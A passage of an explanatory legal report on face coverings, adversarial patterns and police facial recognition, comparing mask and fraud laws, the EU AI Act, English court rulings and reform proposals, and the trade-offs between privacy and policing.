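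A fabric mask with a computed pattern counts as a mask under these laws because it hides half the face from everyone. Glasses, a forehead patch or painted stripes are harder to classify.

Under French government guidance from 2011, the ban covers clothing that makes a person impossible to identify. A passer-by could still identify someone wearing patterned glasses. Hong Kong's regulation covers anything on the face that is likely to prevent identification, and it expressly includes paint. Computer-designed face paint could therefore be illegal at a lawful march, but the regulation does not make clear whether it covers paint that prevents a computer, but not an officer, from recognising the wearer.

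The English offence has the same gap. It covers an item that conceals a person's identity but doesn't specify from whom. A prosecutor could argue that glasses conceal the wearer's identity if they defeat a police camera, and the defence could answer that any officer could still recognise the wearer. The prosecutor would also have to show that the pattern worked, which would be difficult because many patterns fail against software they weren't designed for.

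The 1994 power is easier to use against a pattern because it depends on what an officer reasonably believes the wearer is trying to do. Where it is in force, an officer who recognises glasses sold as protection from face recognition could plausibly order the wearer to take them off, even if the glasses have no effect on the camera.

One major statute, the EU's AI Act, mentions the technique under the term "adversarial examples" and requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to ensure the systems withstand it. The Act does not forbid anyone to wear an adversarial pattern.

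### Deceiving an identity check

Fraud laws rarely depend on whether someone impersonates another person with a silicone mask, an injected video or adversarial glasses. Prosecutors may still choose an offence other than fraud, such as the misuse of personal information in the Shanghai case.

In England, the Fraud Act 2006 punishes dishonest false representations with up to ten years in prison, and it expressly covers those made to a machine, even if no human receives them. The offender must intend to gain money or property or cause someone else to lose it, which fits a false benefit claim but not necessarily a border crossing. The Identity Documents Act 2010 covers much of what the Fraud Act leaves out. It allows up to ten years in prison for possessing someone else's passport, or one obtained with false information, in order to use it as proof of identity. If a traveller carries a friend's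 passport with a blended photograph, both the traveller and the friend could be guilty under this Act.

The Crime and Policing Act allows police to intervene earlier by making it an offence to possess or supply certain articles made or adapted for fraud over phone or internet networks, unless the person has a good reason or lawful authority. The offence applies only to articles that ministers list in regulations. These can include information in electronic form, so ministers could list software that feeds false video into identity checks.

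In Hong Kong, fraud carries up to 14 years in prison. US federal law punishes false statements in a passport application, and adds two years to the sentence for many other crimes if the offender used a real person's identity. France has a separate offence intended to protect criminal records from false names. Someone who takes another person's name in circumstances that could lead to that person's prosecution faces five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, compared with one year and €15,000 for ordinary identity theft.

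### Police powers to scan faces

The EU has the strictest limits on live face recognition. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned police from using it in public places, with three groups of exceptions:

- searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevention of a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life or safety
- searches for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry at least four years in prison

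A country must pass its own law to use the exceptions, and a court or an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage. Whetton writes that Hungary used face recognition to target people who attended Budapest Pride in 2025. The Act would not have allowed live scanning for this, because attending a banned march is not one of the listed crimes, but the ban would not have covered a later search of recordings.

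Britain has no statute specifically on police use of facial recognition. According to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), police use live facial recognition under their common law powers, which come from court decisions, and must also follow data protection, human rights and equality laws. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

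In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) considered whether London's police had the same problem. Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's September 2024 policy let officers use facial recognition in virtually any busy place in London. 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026) reports that the court rejected the challenge. The claimants had accepted that police have the power to use the technology and did not argue that its use was disproportionate, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a particular deployment, such as one at a peaceful protest, would be disproportionate.

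Both the government and its critics call the current rules a patchwork. Privacy International (2026) wants any new law to start from whether police should use these technologies at all, and to prohibit the most harmful ones. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, proposes a milder law. Police would have to believe that wanted people could be in an area before scanning there, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law would also apply to other public bodies.

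William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but thinks it lacks detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. On 17 November he was still waiting for the Police Reform Bill to go before Parliament. Eight days later, in *New inquiry* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee announced a wider investigation of police technology.

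In November 2026, Hong Kong police activated face recognition across their network of AI-equipped street cameras, according to CaraComp's *Hong Kong Police Force* (2026), which relies on a report by Hong Kong Free Press. The police plan to connect about 60,000 cameras by 2028. The police chief promised not to abuse the system, but no law regulates how police use AI, and the force has not published its rules for checking or challenging a match. Together with the mask regulation, the system could leave someone at a lawful march with no legal way to hide from the cameras.

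The United States has no general federal statute on police face recognition, so the rules differ from town to town. CaraComp contrasts two neighbouring North Dakota forces that dealt with the same fraud case. Fargo's police had no policy when a false match led to the arrest of Angela Lipps, whereas West Fargo's force limited the software to trained officers and forbade arrests based on a match alone.

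### Is there a right to avoid recognition?

In England, it is normally legal to cover your face near a police camera. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, national guidance that predates the 2026 offence, says police can't normally make people remove clothing just because they are passing the camera. The exception is an order under the 1994 law. People are free to cover their faces because no law forbids it, and Parliament can narrow that freedom, as it did for protests.

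A member of the public asked the Office of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for documents confirming a right to wear face coverings near these cameras. The Office replied that it held none and that the subject was outside its remit (*BSCC-FOI-1325-HD*, 2025). This doesn't settle whether people have that right, because they don't need an official document to do something lawful.

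Privacy advocates have their best case at protests, where a scan can link a name to a political opinion. Whetton cites John Catt, a peaceful campaigner in his nineties. British police kept 66 entries on his attendance at protests, and the European Court of Human Rights found that holding them indefinitely violated his privacy. Whetton also describes police sending footage of a disabled anti-fracking protester to the department that paid his benefits. The European Court has also ruled against Russia for using face recognition to track down a peaceful demonstrator. Protesters may also fear being identified by employers or, if their immigration status is insecure, by the state.

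In November 2025 Whetton wrote that British police had not yet used live facial recognition at a protest. They first did so on 16 May 2026, at an anti-immigration demonstration in London, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). Before the demonstration, Big Brother Watch (2026) had warned that scanning would discourage many people from expressing their views, and said that police could already detain anyone who used violence. The mask offence came into force six weeks after the demonstration.

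The police side can reply that masks matter precisely when there is violence. An officer can detain an attacker he can reach, but if a masked man throws a bottle and disappears into the crowd, his victim may never get justice. Police who can't pick him out may also have to treat everyone around him as a threat, including peaceful protesters. Away from protests, the Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. An effective disguise would have helped these suspects as much as it helps a nervous demonstrator.

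The Home Office also reports that crime in Croydon fell 10.5 per cent from the previous year, but without a comparison area it is impossible to know how much the cameras contributed. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) gives 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in all of London in the first four months of 2026. This figure and the Croydon arrest count can both be right only if at least 129 of the Croydon arrests came before January 2026, or if the two sources count arrests differently.

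In *Masking protest*, Sampson (2026), a former UK Biometrics Commissioner, treats masks and AI surveillance together as a worldwide problem of identity and accountability for police.

A false match harms someone who has done nothing wrong. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024 because the software had matched him with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted the match but still made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The force later paid him a settlement. Big Brother Watch describes a worse case, in which police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a crime in a city he had never visited and held him for ten hours.

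According to the Home Office guide, the chance of a false alert is at most 1 in 6,000 for each person who isn't on a watchlist of 10,000. At that rate, 1.7 million scans would produce about 280 false alerts, more than six for every arrest in the Statewatch figures. This is a worst case, and officers should dismiss many false alerts before approaching anyone.

By the guide's figures, about 11 of every 100 wanted people would pass unnoticed even without trying to hide. If one of them attacks somebody the next day, the victim will never know that a missed match contributed to the harm. Disguises add to these misses by an unknown amount. Lowering the match threshold would reduce the misses but harm some innocent people through false matches.

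If police designate an area too readily, people with a medical or religious reason to cover their faces are most at risk of wrongful arrest. The Act makes this easy because it requires only that offences are likely, even if violence is not. Whetton mentions a pro-Palestine protest in October 2025 with nearly 500 arrests, only one of them for common assault. Police could have designated that area because they expected arrests, even if the crowd was peaceful. He cites European guidelines that advise against routine mask bans without demonstrable evidence of imminent violence.

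Police have a strong case for unmasking a crowd when they have evidence that people in it will use masks to commit violence. The case is much weaker at a march where they expect only minor offences. Privacy objections to face scanning are strong at a lawful protest, but weaker when police use a camera to find people wanted for serious crimes, delete everyone else's data at once and check each match properly.

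A mask hides the wearer from both people and software. If a pattern fooled only software, officers and witnesses could still recognise the wearer, so he would remain accountable to the people around him, but police could not use cameras to check thousands of marchers against a list. Police would object that nobody can search hours of footage by eye, and that a wanted man could wear the pattern too. Lawmakers have not had to choose between these arguments, because nobody has yet shown that a pattern works reliably against a police system.
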